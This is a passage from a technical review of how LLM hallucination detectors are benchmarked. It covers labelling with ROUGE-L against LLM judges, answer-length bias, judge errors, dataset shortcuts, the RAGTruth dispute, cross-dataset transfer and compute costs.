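Santilli and colleagues ran eight detectors on four datasets (TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ-Open and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions) and four models of about 7 billion parameters each. They labelled the same answers with seven rules, including word overlap, embedding similarity and LLM judges. They prompted the models for "a single brief but complete sentence", so most answers were longer than the reference answers, which are often one or two words.

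The ranking of the detectors changed with the rule, and whole-answer probability, perplexity and trained probes moved the most. To decide which rule to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people judge each of 450 answers from one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B. An LLM judge and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether two texts are consistent, agreed best with the human verdicts. ROUGE-L recall came next. It measures only how much of the reference appears in the answer, so it doesn't penalize extra words. The usual form of ROUGE-L and the embedding similarities did worse and were sensitive to the cut-off, and the best cut-off differed between datasets.

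Santilli and colleagues also tested answer length alone as a detector. It was competitive under the word-overlap and embedding rules but came last under the LLM judges, as we would expect if the older rules rewarded detectors for tracking length. However, the main judge, Qwen2.5-72B, belongs to the same family as the model whose answers people checked, so its agreement with human judgments might be lower for other models' answers.

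In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues compared two rules for labelling answers, ROUGE-L with a cut-off of 0.3 and GPT-4o-mini as an LLM judge. The table shows AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B when the prompt contained no solved examples. The averages cover NQ-Open, SQuAD and TriviaQA. LogDet and eRank measure how much the activations vary within a single answer.

| Detector | Llama average, ROUGE-L | Llama average, judge | Mistral average, ROUGE-L | Mistral average, judge | Mistral on NQ-Open, ROUGE-L | Mistral on NQ-Open, judge |
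|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| LogDet | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 | 0.628 | 0.508 |
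| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 | 0.934 | 0.634 |

In all three settings, answer length is the best detector with ROUGE-L labels, but semantic entropy is the best with the judge's labels.

EigenScore is the clearest case of a false gain. Under ROUGE-L it beats semantic entropy by 0.012 with Llama and 0.035 with Mistral, which are typical margins for a published improvement. Under the judge it loses by 0.074 and 0.056. EigenScore also correlates strongly with answer length, at 0.83 and 0.89 for the two models. Janiak and colleagues had adapted eRank as a new detector, and it scored as high as 0.925 under ROUGE-L. They report it as a negative result because its performance didn't hold up under the judge, and they present it as an example of how ROUGE can mislead method developers.

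The paper's abstract reports drops of "up to 45.9%", which refers to perplexity's score falling from 0.852 to 0.584 with Mistral on NQ-Open. Janiak and colleagues divided the fall of 0.268 by the lower score. Readers would normally assume it was divided by the original score, which gives about 31%. Guessing scores 0.5, so perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

The 0.852 is puzzling because perplexity should do badly under ROUGE-L. Mistral's perplexity tends to fall as answers get longer, and ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong. Janiak and colleagues may have reversed any score with an AUROC below 0.5, since none of the AUROCs in the paper's full tables is below 0.5, even for detectors that barely work. If they did so here, the answers labelled wrong tended to have *low* perplexity, and the 0.852 is weak evidence that uncertainty predicts errors.

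Some scores rose when the judge's labels replaced ROUGE-L's, which means ROUGE-L had understated how well those detectors performed. This happened in eight of the 36 combinations of detector, model and dataset in the main comparison, which leaves out answer length. Seven of the eight used Llama. Semantic entropy with Llama on TriviaQA, for example, rose from 0.769 to 0.832.

ROUGE-L distorted the labels most when answers were wordy. Janiak and colleagues asked for answers "as briefly as possible", but the models often gave longer ones. ROUGE-L counted only 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers as right, while the judge counted 39.0%. For example, ROUGE-L penalises the answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" because the reference is just "1813". When the prompt included five solved examples, the models copied their short format and the gap narrowed. With Llama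 on NQ-Open, the two scoring methods then gave almost the same accuracy (28.1% and 29.2%), and perplexity's average AUROC over the three datasets was the same under both. Results scored with ROUGE-L are therefore more credible if the models' answers were as short as the references.

The human check in the same paper supports the judge over ROUGE-L, but it doesn't measure how often either is wrong on ordinary answers. Janiak and colleagues had three annotators label 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers, chosen to include many cases where the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed. Agreement with the annotators, corrected for chance, was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. On a random sample, both figures would probably be higher and closer together. The check still shows that ROUGE-L erred mainly by marking right answers as wrong. It caught about 96% of the wrong answers, the same as the judge, but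 60% of the answers it flagged were right.

Choosing a favourable rule can also produce a gain. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) counted how often each detector finished in the top three on question-answering tests, first with results averaged over several LLM judges and then with whichever rule gave that detector its best result. Perplexity's share rose from 12.5% to 44.4%, and the share for a detector that uses only the least likely token rose from 12.5% to 50%. Nobody has shown that researchers choose rules to produce gains, but the published rules and cut-offs vary so much that a researcher could pick a favourable one without departing from normal practice.

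### Is length a real sign of hallucination?

The two main papers appear to disagree about how well response length detects hallucinations. Santilli and colleagues found it the worst detector when LLM judges provided the labels. Janiak and colleagues conclude that simple length measures can rival semantic entropy, even with labels from an LLM judge. Several differences between the experiments could explain the disagreement.

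First, the two papers measured different things. Santilli and colleagues used the length of one answer, in tokens or characters. Janiak and colleagues also tried the average length of ten sampled answers and the standard deviation of those lengths, and their strongest results come from these two measures. With solved examples in the prompt, the standard deviation averaged 0.751 for Llama, against 0.773 for semantic entropy. For Mistral, the average length scored 0.713 against 0.732, but the standard deviation was the worst detector, at 0.610. Someone who picks the better measure for each model after seeing the results gets some of the lead by luck. The standard deviation is also a crude measure of agreement between samples, because samples that say different things tend to differ in length. The length of a single answer scored 0.671 with Llama, the lowest of the eight detectors in that comparison,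 which matches what Santilli and colleagues found.

The prompts differed too. A model told to be as brief as possible may give a bare name when it is sure and add an explanation when it isn't, so the length of its answer reflects its confidence. A model told to write one complete sentence has less room to vary the length. Janiak and colleagues' own data fit this explanation. Wrong answers were on average more than twice as long as right ones when they asked for the briefest answer, but almost exactly the same length when they asked for a detailed one.

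Refusals may also contribute to false gains. Llama declined to answer 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when the prompt included solved examples, and Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations. If refusals tend to differ in length from other answers, a length measure would flag some of them without detecting any false statement.

The results of Ielanskyi and colleagues fall in between. When labels were averaged over judges, answer length was among the top three detectors in 31% of their question-answering tests, compared with 12.5% for semantic entropy and 56% for length-normalised semantic entropy. The rank of length therefore depends heavily on the set-up, and it is not always last when judges provide the labels.

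Length predicts hallucination more reliably in longer texts, since every extra sentence is another chance to say something false. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that describe chest X-rays. A classifier that used only response length reached an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence and the question type raised it to just 0.858. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the share of hallucinated responses on one dataset rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest fifth.

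Answer length can be a real signal, an artefact of the labels, or both, and a good test has to separate them. One way is to check whether a detector's scores still correlate with length after controlling for correctness. *The First Token Knows* (2026) does this for a detector that uses the model's confidence at the start of its answer. With Llama on PopQA, the correlation between confidence and length shrank from −0.16 to −0.02, so nearly all of the link came from wrong answers being longer. On TriviaQA it shrank only from −0.23 to −0.18, which leaves some dependence on length itself. Vashurin and colleagues instead correct the scores by fitting a straight line that predicts a detector's score from answer length and subtracting the prediction. For tasks where quality really does change with length, they estimate that trend separately and add it back.

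### What LLM judges get wrong

Scoring answers with a language model that compares meanings, instead of by word overlap, works well for simple questions. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), an LLM judge agreed with a human annotator on at least 98% of answers for each of three types of factual question. The annotator followed the same guidelines as the judge, which helps agreement, but the agreement is still far higher than any reported for ROUGE-L.

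Judges do less well when an answer contains more than the reference. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) collected 900 answers from three models to questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. One person labelled all 900 answers, and a second labelled 300 of them and agreed with the first on 90%. Under their factual criterion, an answer is a hallucination if it contradicts the reference or contains a specific detail that is false. By that standard, 401 of the 900 answers were hallucinations.

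Valjakka and colleagues then had seven LLM judges check the same answers for hallucinations, using different prompts. A strict prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference doesn't support. Under a factual prompt, details missing from the reference counted as hallucinations only if they were false. The table shows the combined errors of four of the judges over all 900 answers.

| Judge | Right answers flagged, strict prompt | Hallucinations missed, strict prompt | Right answers flagged, factual prompt | Hallucinations missed, factual prompt |
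|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Llama-3-8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

Under the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged about three quarters of the correct answers. It flagged 144 of the 147 correct answers written by Mistral-7B, which left almost nothing for a detector to tell apart. True information added to the answers caused much of this flagging. When Valjakka and colleagues removed the extra material from a set of answers, the share of correct answers flagged fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

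GPT-5.4 followed its instructions to treat the reference as the truth and ignore outside knowledge. Claude Opus 4.7 applied the same instructions more loosely and came closer to the human labels, so model strength alone doesn't determine how well a judge matches them. A better prompt isn't enough to make a weak model a good judge either. With the factual prompt, Llama-3-8B missed 260 of the 401 hallucinations.

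Two points limit how far these findings apply to published benchmarks. Valjakka and colleagues wrote the factual prompt to match the rules their annotators followed, so some improvement was built in. The strict prompt is also harsher than some prompts in use, such as the judge prompt in *The Illusion of Progress*, which includes a solved example that accepts a correct name followed by extra detail. Still, this kind of error is worrying because additions make answers longer, so a judge that penalizes true additions brings back the length bias that judges were supposed to remove.

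Judges agree less with human labels on tasks other than short questions. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang et al., 2025) compared six types of automatic hallucination measure, including word overlap, embedding similarity and GPT-4 as a judge, on five sets of human-labelled dialogue and question-answering responses. GPT-4 had the best average of the individual measures, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.74, compared with 0.50 to 0.56 for guessing. A classifier trained on dialogue beat GPT-4 on two of the five sets. The measures also correlated weakly with one another.

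Kulkarni and colleagues then applied the measures to responses from 37 models with between 125 million and 70 billion parameters. The measures gave conflicting results on whether larger models hallucinate less. Larger models consistently did better only when GPT-4 judged the responses. One reason for the conflict was that the Gemma models often declined to answer, which raised their scores under GPT-4 but lowered them on a measure of similarity to the source text. The models' responses had no human labels, so the experiment shows how much the choice of measure matters but can't show which was correct.

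Human labels are also imperfect. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), two adjudicators reviewed summaries where the original human labels conflicted with the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini. They often sided with the models when the models gave reasons and cited the relevant text. Some of the original labels were probably careless, though fluent explanations may also have swayed the adjudicators.

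### Do LLM judges solve the problem or move it?

For short factual answers, LLM judges solve most of the labelling problem. Santilli and colleagues and Janiak and colleagues used different judges, models and prompts, and both found that judges match human judgments better than ROUGE-L does. The choice of judge also seems to matter little here. Janiak and colleagues found that chance-corrected agreement between GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4.1 was 0.94 on TriviaQA, 0.88 on NQ-Open and 0.85 on SQuAD. It was 0.71 on TruthfulQA, and they dropped that dataset. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* found that changing the judge did not affect the detectors' results, even on a dataset where one judge flagged fewer answers than the other.

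*Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses an LLM judge as a rival detector, and the judge's errors still correlated weakly with length (0.17). A more serious risk, and one harder to see than length bias, arises when the detector is itself a language model, as with P(True), stated confidence or the trained grader HCPD. Such a detector may favour the same phrasing as the judge or make the same factual errors, and would then be scored as correct where the judge is wrong. Santilli and colleagues warn of this risk but did not measure it. They expect the effect to be limited because judges make few errors on short questions, but that reason is weaker for longer answers.

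Even a good judge mislabels enough answers to make small gains hard to measure. With the factual prompt, GPT-5.4 mislabelled 123 of Valjakka and colleagues' 900 answers. If those errors were random, the formula at the start of this section would shrink every gap between detectors by about 28%, so a true lead of 0.030 would appear as about 0.022. Ielanskyi and colleagues also found that a detector's AUROC can vary with a standard deviation of up to 0.04 depending on the judge and prompt used for labelling, and that averaging over four judges roughly halves that variation. Many of the improvements over semantic entropy are no larger than 0.04.

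## Do detectors still work on other data and other models?

A dataset with correct labels is still a poor test of detectors if the wording of an answer reveals its label. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, argue that several popular datasets have this flaw. They tested 22 detectors on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, but only four detectors on two datasets with the other eleven models.

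### A shortcut in ready-made answers

HaluEval, one of the six datasets, has a right and a wrong answer to each question, and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones. The model under test reads these answers and does not write its own. If ChatGPT's wrong answers share a recognisable style, a probe can learn that style and score highly without detecting whether an answer is true.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured the problem with a control called TxtEmb, which never runs a language model. It converts texts into lists of word counts, gives rare words more weight (a standard technique called TF-IDF), and measures how similar two lists are. TxtEmb reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, 0.89 on a legal dataset, 0.71 on the medical dataset MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA.

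The formula in the paper can't have produced these numbers. It compares the wrong answer to a question with the reference answer:

$$s = \cos\big(\mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\mathrm{hal}}),\ \mathrm{tfidf}(r_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

That is one number per question, so the right and wrong answers to the same question tie. The test used one right and one wrong answer for each of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, so the AUROC would be exactly 0.5. The actual control must score each answer separately, perhaps by its similarity to the reference. If so, it uses the answer key, and its 0.98 shows that right and wrong answers differ in wording, but not how easily a detector without the key could exploit the difference.

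A second, more convincing experiment tested Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT, a probe that measures how activations change between a model's upper layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's ready-made answers and 0.62 when the model wrote its own. The shortcut may not explain the whole drop, because a model's own mistakes are probably harder to spot than errors ChatGPT made on request.

The paper's own results don't support its broad conclusion that such artefacts explain much of the field's reported progress. Six of the 22 detectors scored above 0.85 on HaluEval, of which five were the paper's own methods and the sixth was HaMI, a published probe. The other 13 published detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.58 even though the shortcut was available to them, so it can't have inflated their results here.

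The finding also doesn't carry over to the standard test datasets, TriviaQA, Natural Questions, CoQA and SQuAD, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu did not use. In these datasets, the answering model normally writes its own answers and nobody plants the errors, though other surface features can still correlate with the labels, as answer length does under ROUGE-L. Of the 13 original papers that Li and colleagues list, only the one on ICR Probe, which tracks how activations change from layer to layer, used HaluEval. Azaria and Mitchell's true and false statements are also ready-made, but many of the false ones differ from a true one by a single swapped value, which leaves little room for a difference in style.

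Detectors still score somewhat higher than the control. On HaluBench, a set of questions and answers from several fields, DRIFT and Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA probe both scored 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 over the twelve models. Hussain and Kantarcioglu treat HaluBench as free of the shortcut, but the control scores near 0.50 in one of their figures and 0.77 in their main table. If the table is right, wording probably explains part of the 0.91. On TruthfulQA, SAPLMA scored 0.75 and the control scored 0.69.

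The paper's individual scores need caution. For example, three tables give 0.55, 0.89 and 0.40 for DRIFT on MedHallu. The general warning about ready-made answers is more reliable than any single score.

### Seventeen datasets under one protocol

In OpenHalDet, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, each of four models (two Llama and two Qwen, with 3 to 14 billion parameters) writes its own answers, GPT-4o-mini labels them, and every detector scores the same answers. The 17 datasets include summaries, mathematics, code, calls to software tools and multilingual reading questions. The table gives AUROCs with Llama-3.1-8B for some of the detectors, including MIND, a probe that reads the model's last layer.

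| Detector | TriviaQA | News summaries | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 0.920 | 0.644 | 0.810 | 0.554 | 0.665 | 0.661 |
| Perplexity | 0.910 | 0.644 | 0.783 | 0.638 | 0.832 | 0.692 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.709 | 0.521 | 0.509 | 0.666 | 0.602 | 0.648 |
| EigenScore | 0.730 | 0.508 | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.622 | 0.530 |
| SAPLMA | 0.917 | 0.666 | 0.833 | 0.712 | 0.932 | 0.682 |
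| MIND | 0.869 | 0.618 | 0.841 | 0.640 | 0.922 | 0.727 |
| PRISM | 0.913 | 0.677 | 0.811 | 0.678 | 0.875 | 0.614 |

No detector leads in more than two of the six columns. Every detector scores between 0.19 and 0.28 higher on TriviaQA than on news summaries. A paper that tests only on trivia would miss this gap, and it would also miss differences between detectors that appear on other tasks. For example, Perplexity and SAPLMA score almost the same on TriviaQA, but SAPLMA leads by 0.10 on tool use.

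No level of access to the model is consistently best. With Llama-3.2-3B, grey-box detectors average 0.665 over all datasets, black-box detectors 0.661 and white-box detectors 0.659. Individual detectors differ much more. For every model, the best detector overall is white-box, either SAPLMA or MIND, with an average between 0.75 and 0.78. Yet CCS, also white-box, averages only 0.57 to 0.60.

Li and colleagues trained SAPLMA and MIND on three fifths of the answers from each dataset, labelled by the same judge that marked the test answers. This gave both methods an advantage over perplexity and semantic entropy. (MIND was originally trained without such labels, but Li and colleagues changed this to make it work on all 17 datasets.) The results therefore show how well a probe can do when its user has answers from the same dataset, labelled by the same judge. Labels don't guarantee success, since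 ICR Probe had them too and averaged about 0.6.

Semantic entropy's poor results may come partly from the implementation. Li and colleagues drew five samples per question where Farquhar and colleagues drew ten, and they used a different entailment model because the usual one wouldn't run on their system. They also report 0.910 for perplexity on TriviaQA, while other teams reported 0.81 and 0.65 for the same detector, dataset and model. A shared protocol lets readers compare detectors within one benchmark, but it doesn't show which set-up is right.

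Small differences in the code results mean little. For Llama-3.2-3B, the test set from HumanEval, one of the two programming datasets, had 33 answers, and the 95% interval for SAPLMA's AUROC ran from 0.56 to 0.94. Li and colleagues also use the test set to choose whether a high or low score from each detector indicates a hallucination, so no AUROC can fall below 0.5. With 33 answers, about a third of them in one class, a detector that scored answers at random would average roughly 0.59 under this rule.

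The benchmark also measured how long detectors take to run, which most papers leave out. The table shows the time needed for 100 examples with Llama-3.2-3B and the average AUROC over four datasets.

| Detector | Seconds per 100 examples | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4.5 | 0.773 |
| Lexical similarity | 435 | 0.768 |
| SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | 441 | 0.770 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 435 | 0.815 |
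| Semantic entropy | 444 | 0.644 |

Perplexity performs as well as two of the sampling methods with about a hundredth of the computation. Length-normalised entropy scores 0.04 higher than perplexity, but that lead is uncertain because each dataset had only about 20 test answers.

### The dispute over RAGTruth

The two benchmarks give conflicting results on RAGTruth. This dataset tests hallucination in the source sense, meaning that a model must write text supported by the documents or data it receives. It contains nearly 18,000 responses from six models, in which human annotators marked the unsupported words. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on it and call it an unsolved benchmark. Li and colleagues report 0.78 for SAPLMA and 0.80 for PRISM with Llama-3.1-8B.

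The paper's main table contradicts the first claim. A probe based on how much activations vary across ten sampled answers scored 0.78, while PRISM scored 0.39. The two studies still conflict on SAPLMA, which scored 0.46 in one and 0.78 in the other.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested on 100 of their 500 answers, split about 31 to 69. On a test set that small, the AUROC of a detector that guesses at random has a standard error of 0.06, so guessing would produce most of the scores they report. But a detector with a true AUROC of 0.78 would almost never score 0.46, so chance can't explain a gap that large.

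A third study helps distinguish the possible causes. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) had a separate model read each finished response together with its source, then trained a linear probe on that model's activations. They tried four reader models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| | Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Li and colleagues | Rathmayr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
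| Who wrote the answers | Unclear | The model under test | The six original models |
| Who labelled them | Human annotators | GPT-4o-mini | Human annotators |
| Answers for training | 400 | Three fifths of the set | 15,090 |
| Model whose activations the probe reads | Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | Four separate readers |
| AUROC of the main probes | 0.46 to 0.47 | 0.78 to 0.80 | 0.88 to 0.89 |

Rathmayr and colleagues' probes worked well on human labels and on text that the probed model had not written, so neither condition can explain the near-chance scores in *PARALLAX*.

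The small amount of training data is a more likely explanation. DRIFT computes 49,164 features per answer with Llama-3.3-70B but had only 400 training answers. Rathmayr and colleagues found that probes can memorise even a much larger training set. Without a limit on its capacity, one probe scored 0.9995 on its training answers and 0.80 on new ones. Compressing its input to 512 numbers raised its score on new answers to 0.89. Similarly, in the cost test by Li and colleagues, SAPLMA averaged 0.58 after training on about 60 answers per dataset, compared with 0.73 on the same four datasets in the main benchmark. However, DRIFT scored 0.91 on HaluBench, where it also had only 400 training answers. A small training set may be enough only when the difference between right and wrong answers is easy to learn.

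The answers and labels may also be mismatched. Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe RAGTruth as a dataset for which the model responds freely, but the human labels apply to the responses stored in the dataset. If Llama-3.3-70B wrote new answers and the old labels were kept, every detector would score near 0.5 however good it was. The paper's description is consistent with both this procedure and one that used the stored responses.

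The higher figures also have a problem. RAGTruth mixes question answering, summarisation and data-to-text generation, which turns structured data into text. Data-to-text answers contain far more hallucinations than the others. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) exploits this with a deliberately naive classifier that marks every data-to-text answer as a hallucination and every other answer as correct.

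For Llama-2-7B, the test set has 150 answers per task. Annotators found hallucinations in 123 of the data-to-text answers, 52 of the question-answering ones and 51 of the summaries. The naive rule thus catches 123 of 226 hallucinations and passes 197 of 224 correct answers. For a yes-or-no score, AUROC is the average of these two shares:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{123}{226} + \frac{197}{224}\right) \approx 0.712$$

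On the same answers, SAPLMA scored 0.704, a semantic entropy probe 0.714 and the two versions of ReDeEP 0.733 and 0.746. ReDeEP, then the leading method on this dataset, checks how much a model draws on the source and how much on its memory. Within single tasks, the first version of ReDeEP scored 0.64 on question answering, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on data-to-text, so most of its overall score came from telling the tasks apart. A probe can do that easily. One that Dubanowska and colleagues trained to recognise data-to-text prompts, which contain a distinctive data format, made no mistakes.

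This casts doubt on the 0.78 and 0.80 as well, since Li and colleagues report scores only for the whole dataset. Dubanowska and colleagues list hallucination rates for Llama-3-8B of 88% on data-to-text, 52% on question answering and 22% on summaries. If the tasks were equally common, a rule that ranked responses only by task, in that order, would score about 0.80. The calculation shows that recognising the task could produce a score that high, but Li and colleagues used a slightly later model and different labels, so it doesn't show that their probes did this.

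With enough labelled data, probes can still detect unsupported text in RAGTruth, so the dataset is not the dead end that *PARALLAX* describes. Rathmayr and colleagues also report each task separately, and their probes scored 0.86 to 0.88 on data-to-text, 0.86 to 0.87 on question answering and 0.77 to 0.84 on summaries. These scores are somewhat inflated because each task combines answers from six models, whose hallucination rates range from 9% to 56%. Answer length explains little of the performance, since comparing only answers of similar length lowered the best overall score from 0.894 to 0.881.

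### Training on one dataset and testing on another

All the good results for trained probes so far come from tests on the same kind of data as the training set. Users rarely have thousands of labelled answers from their own application, so the score on unfamiliar data matters more.

Dubanowska and colleagues trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD with Llama-2-7B. A linear probe fell from 0.80 to 0.51, SAPLMA from 0.75 to 0.55 and ReDeEP from 0.73 to 0.52. ReDeEP has settings to tune rather than a trained classifier. On Dolly, another dataset with source texts, it scored 0.62 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.50 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

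Transfer between RAGTruth's own tasks was nearly as poor. Most scores lay between 0.45 and 0.60, although SAPLMA reached 0.65 on data-to-text after training on summaries. This test was harsh because Dubanowska and colleagues kept the layers that had worked best on the mixed dataset, where recognising the task helps. Even when trained and tested on the same task, the linear probe scored only 0.56 to 0.60 with those layers.

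Other teams found the same weakness with different methods. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trains a short learned prompt together with a probe. This method usually beats an ordinary linear probe on data like its training data, but neither transfers robustly when trained on two question-answering datasets and tested on a third. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) looked for individual neurons linked to hallucination in five models and six fields of knowledge, such as law and finance. In all five models, classifiers built on these neurons did worse outside the field they were trained on.

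Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence of successful transfer in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, a separate paper from *CHORD*. They trained each detector on one of six datasets and tested it on the other five, then repeated this for all six. The table shows the averages.

| Detector | Trained on labels | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No | 0.643 | 0.630 |
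| EigenScore | No | 0.696 | 0.694 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.576 | 0.579 |
| PRISM | Yes | 0.703 | 0.707 |
| ICR Probe | Yes | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| SpikeScore | Yes | 0.786 | 0.787 |

SAPLMA again loses most of its usefulness on data it wasn't trained on. With Llama-3.1-8B, it averages 0.79 on the five of these datasets that OpenHalDet also covers when trained and tested on the same data. On unfamiliar data, it scores lower than perplexity, which needs no training.

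*Prompt-Guided Internal States for Hallucination Detection of Large Language Models* (2024) attributes poor transfer to activations that carry a lot of information about the subject of a text and little about its truth. Its method, PRISM, therefore places the text inside a prompt that directs the model's attention to truthfulness, then reads the activations. In the comparison above, this adds about 0.13 to SAPLMA's score. That only brings the probe level with EigenScore, which uses no labels.

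SpikeScore, which Deng and colleagues propose, goes further by continuing the conversation. After the first answer, the model receives follow-up prompts until the dialogue has 20 turns, and a SAPLMA probe scores every reply. If *S*<sub>k</sub> is the probe's score at turn *k*, the hallucination score is the sharpest bend in the sequence:

$$\max_k \left| S_{k+1} - 2S_k + S_{k-1} \right|$$

Scores that climb steadily from 0.2 to 0.3 to 0.4 give 0, while scores that jump from 0.2 to 0.8 and fall back to 0.3 give 1.1. The idea is that a model that began with a false answer contradicts itself more as the conversation goes on. A probe trained on another dataset may place all its scores too high or too low, but a constant shift doesn't affect the result because the formula measures only sudden changes.

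Part of SpikeScore's benefit doesn't depend on its probe. When perplexity replaces the probe, the method needs no labels and averages 0.716 with Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.643 for perplexity alone. After training only on CoQA, the method scored 0.82 on RAGTruth with the same model, while SAPLMA scored 0.60. However, SpikeScore has to generate 19 further replies for every answer, more than most sampling methods require.

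These results still need confirmation from another group. ICR Probe averages 0.74 here on data it never trained on. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, it averages only 0.61 with the same model, even though it was trained on data from each test dataset and should therefore do better. The two papers share four authors, so the gap probably reflects a difference in implementation or set-up, and it is larger than SpikeScore's lead over ICR Probe.

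Rathmayr and colleagues found that probes trained on RAGTruth transferred unevenly to HaluEval, scoring 0.84 to 0.94 on question answering, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. Scores were lowest on summaries even though the training data included them. The high scores on question answering are hard to interpret because the wording of HaluEval's answers reveals so much about which ones are hallucinated. The probes never trained on those answers, but a cue such as length could carry over from one dataset to the other. On RAGTruth's question-answering task, a detector that uses only length scores 0.71.

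### Answers from a different model

Changing the answering model seems to hurt detectors less than changing the data, at least when the detectors read finished text. An ordinary probe reads the activations of the model that wrote the answer, so each new answering model needs a new probe. A detector that uses a separate model to read the answer doesn't have this restriction. Rathmayr and colleagues retrained their probe without the answers from one of their six models, then tested it on that model, using prompts that were also kept out of the training data. The AUROC changed by −0.003 on average, and by between −0.018 and +0.013 for individual models.

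*Where Does Reasoning Break?* (2026) found a similar contrast for detectors that look for the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. Its main detector scored between 0.90 and 0.92 for every pairing of training model and test model. On unfamiliar datasets, it scored between 0.59 and 0.91. A second version, called the student, did much worse on some of these datasets, and its scores also varied more between models.

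However, all six models in RAGTruth date from 2023, and the two strongest, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, were the hardest to check. They hallucinated in about 10% of their responses. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe scored 0.81 and 0.82 on them, compared with 0.92 on Llama-2-13B. At the default threshold, its F1 score was about 0.40 for both, compared with 0.76 for all six models together. A threshold that suits a model that often hallucinates raises too many false alarms on one that rarely does, so users would have to choose a new threshold for each new model even if the detector still ranked answers well.

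## Why do researchers keep choosing the same tests?

Researchers keep choosing the standard test partly because it takes little money or work to run. The short-answer datasets are free to download and come with reference answers, so researchers don't have to write questions or look up facts, and a labelling rule marks the model's answers automatically. The answering model is also free. Its 8 billion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about 16 gigabytes, so they fit on one data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 40 gigabytes of memory. Even researchers with large budgets need an open model for detectors that read activations.

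### What one paper costs

Several recent papers state their computing time, which allows a rough estimate of what an experiment costs. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) needed between half an hour and two hours on one Nvidia A100, a common data-centre GPU, for each pairing of a 3,000-question dataset with a model under 10 billion parameters. A detection paper with four datasets and three models has 12 pairings, so a method that runs the model once per question would take 6 to 24 GPU hours. Methods that sample several answers take longer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) reports that semantic entropy, one such method, multiplies computation by 5 to 10, which would mean 30 to 240 hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an A100, the experiment would cost between $12 and $480.

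Published totals tend to be higher, since they cover more methods and extra experiments. *TriLens* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 to 200 GPU hours, and *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports 600 to 800 on older gaming cards. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* took about 700 hours to run 50 uncertainty methods on three models. *HIVE* (2026) is at the expensive end. It is a detector for diffusion language models, which refine a whole text in steps instead of writing it token by token. Its six pairings took 420 to 1,140 hours on the faster H100, not counting pilots and failed runs. Even at $3 an hour, the upper figure comes to about $3,400, far less than a researcher's salary for the same months.

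Labels cost almost nothing if a model supplies them. *The First Token Knows* used a judge with 14 billion parameters and ran every experiment on a single A100, so it needed no paid service. Other researchers pay for GPT-4o-mini, which at its launch price of 15 cents per million input tokens costs about 75 cents to judge 10,000 answers with 500-token prompts. A person who took two minutes per answer would need 333 hours, and a second annotator would double that. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2020), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, describe how machine-learning researchers came to dismiss careful human annotation as "slow and expensive to acquire".

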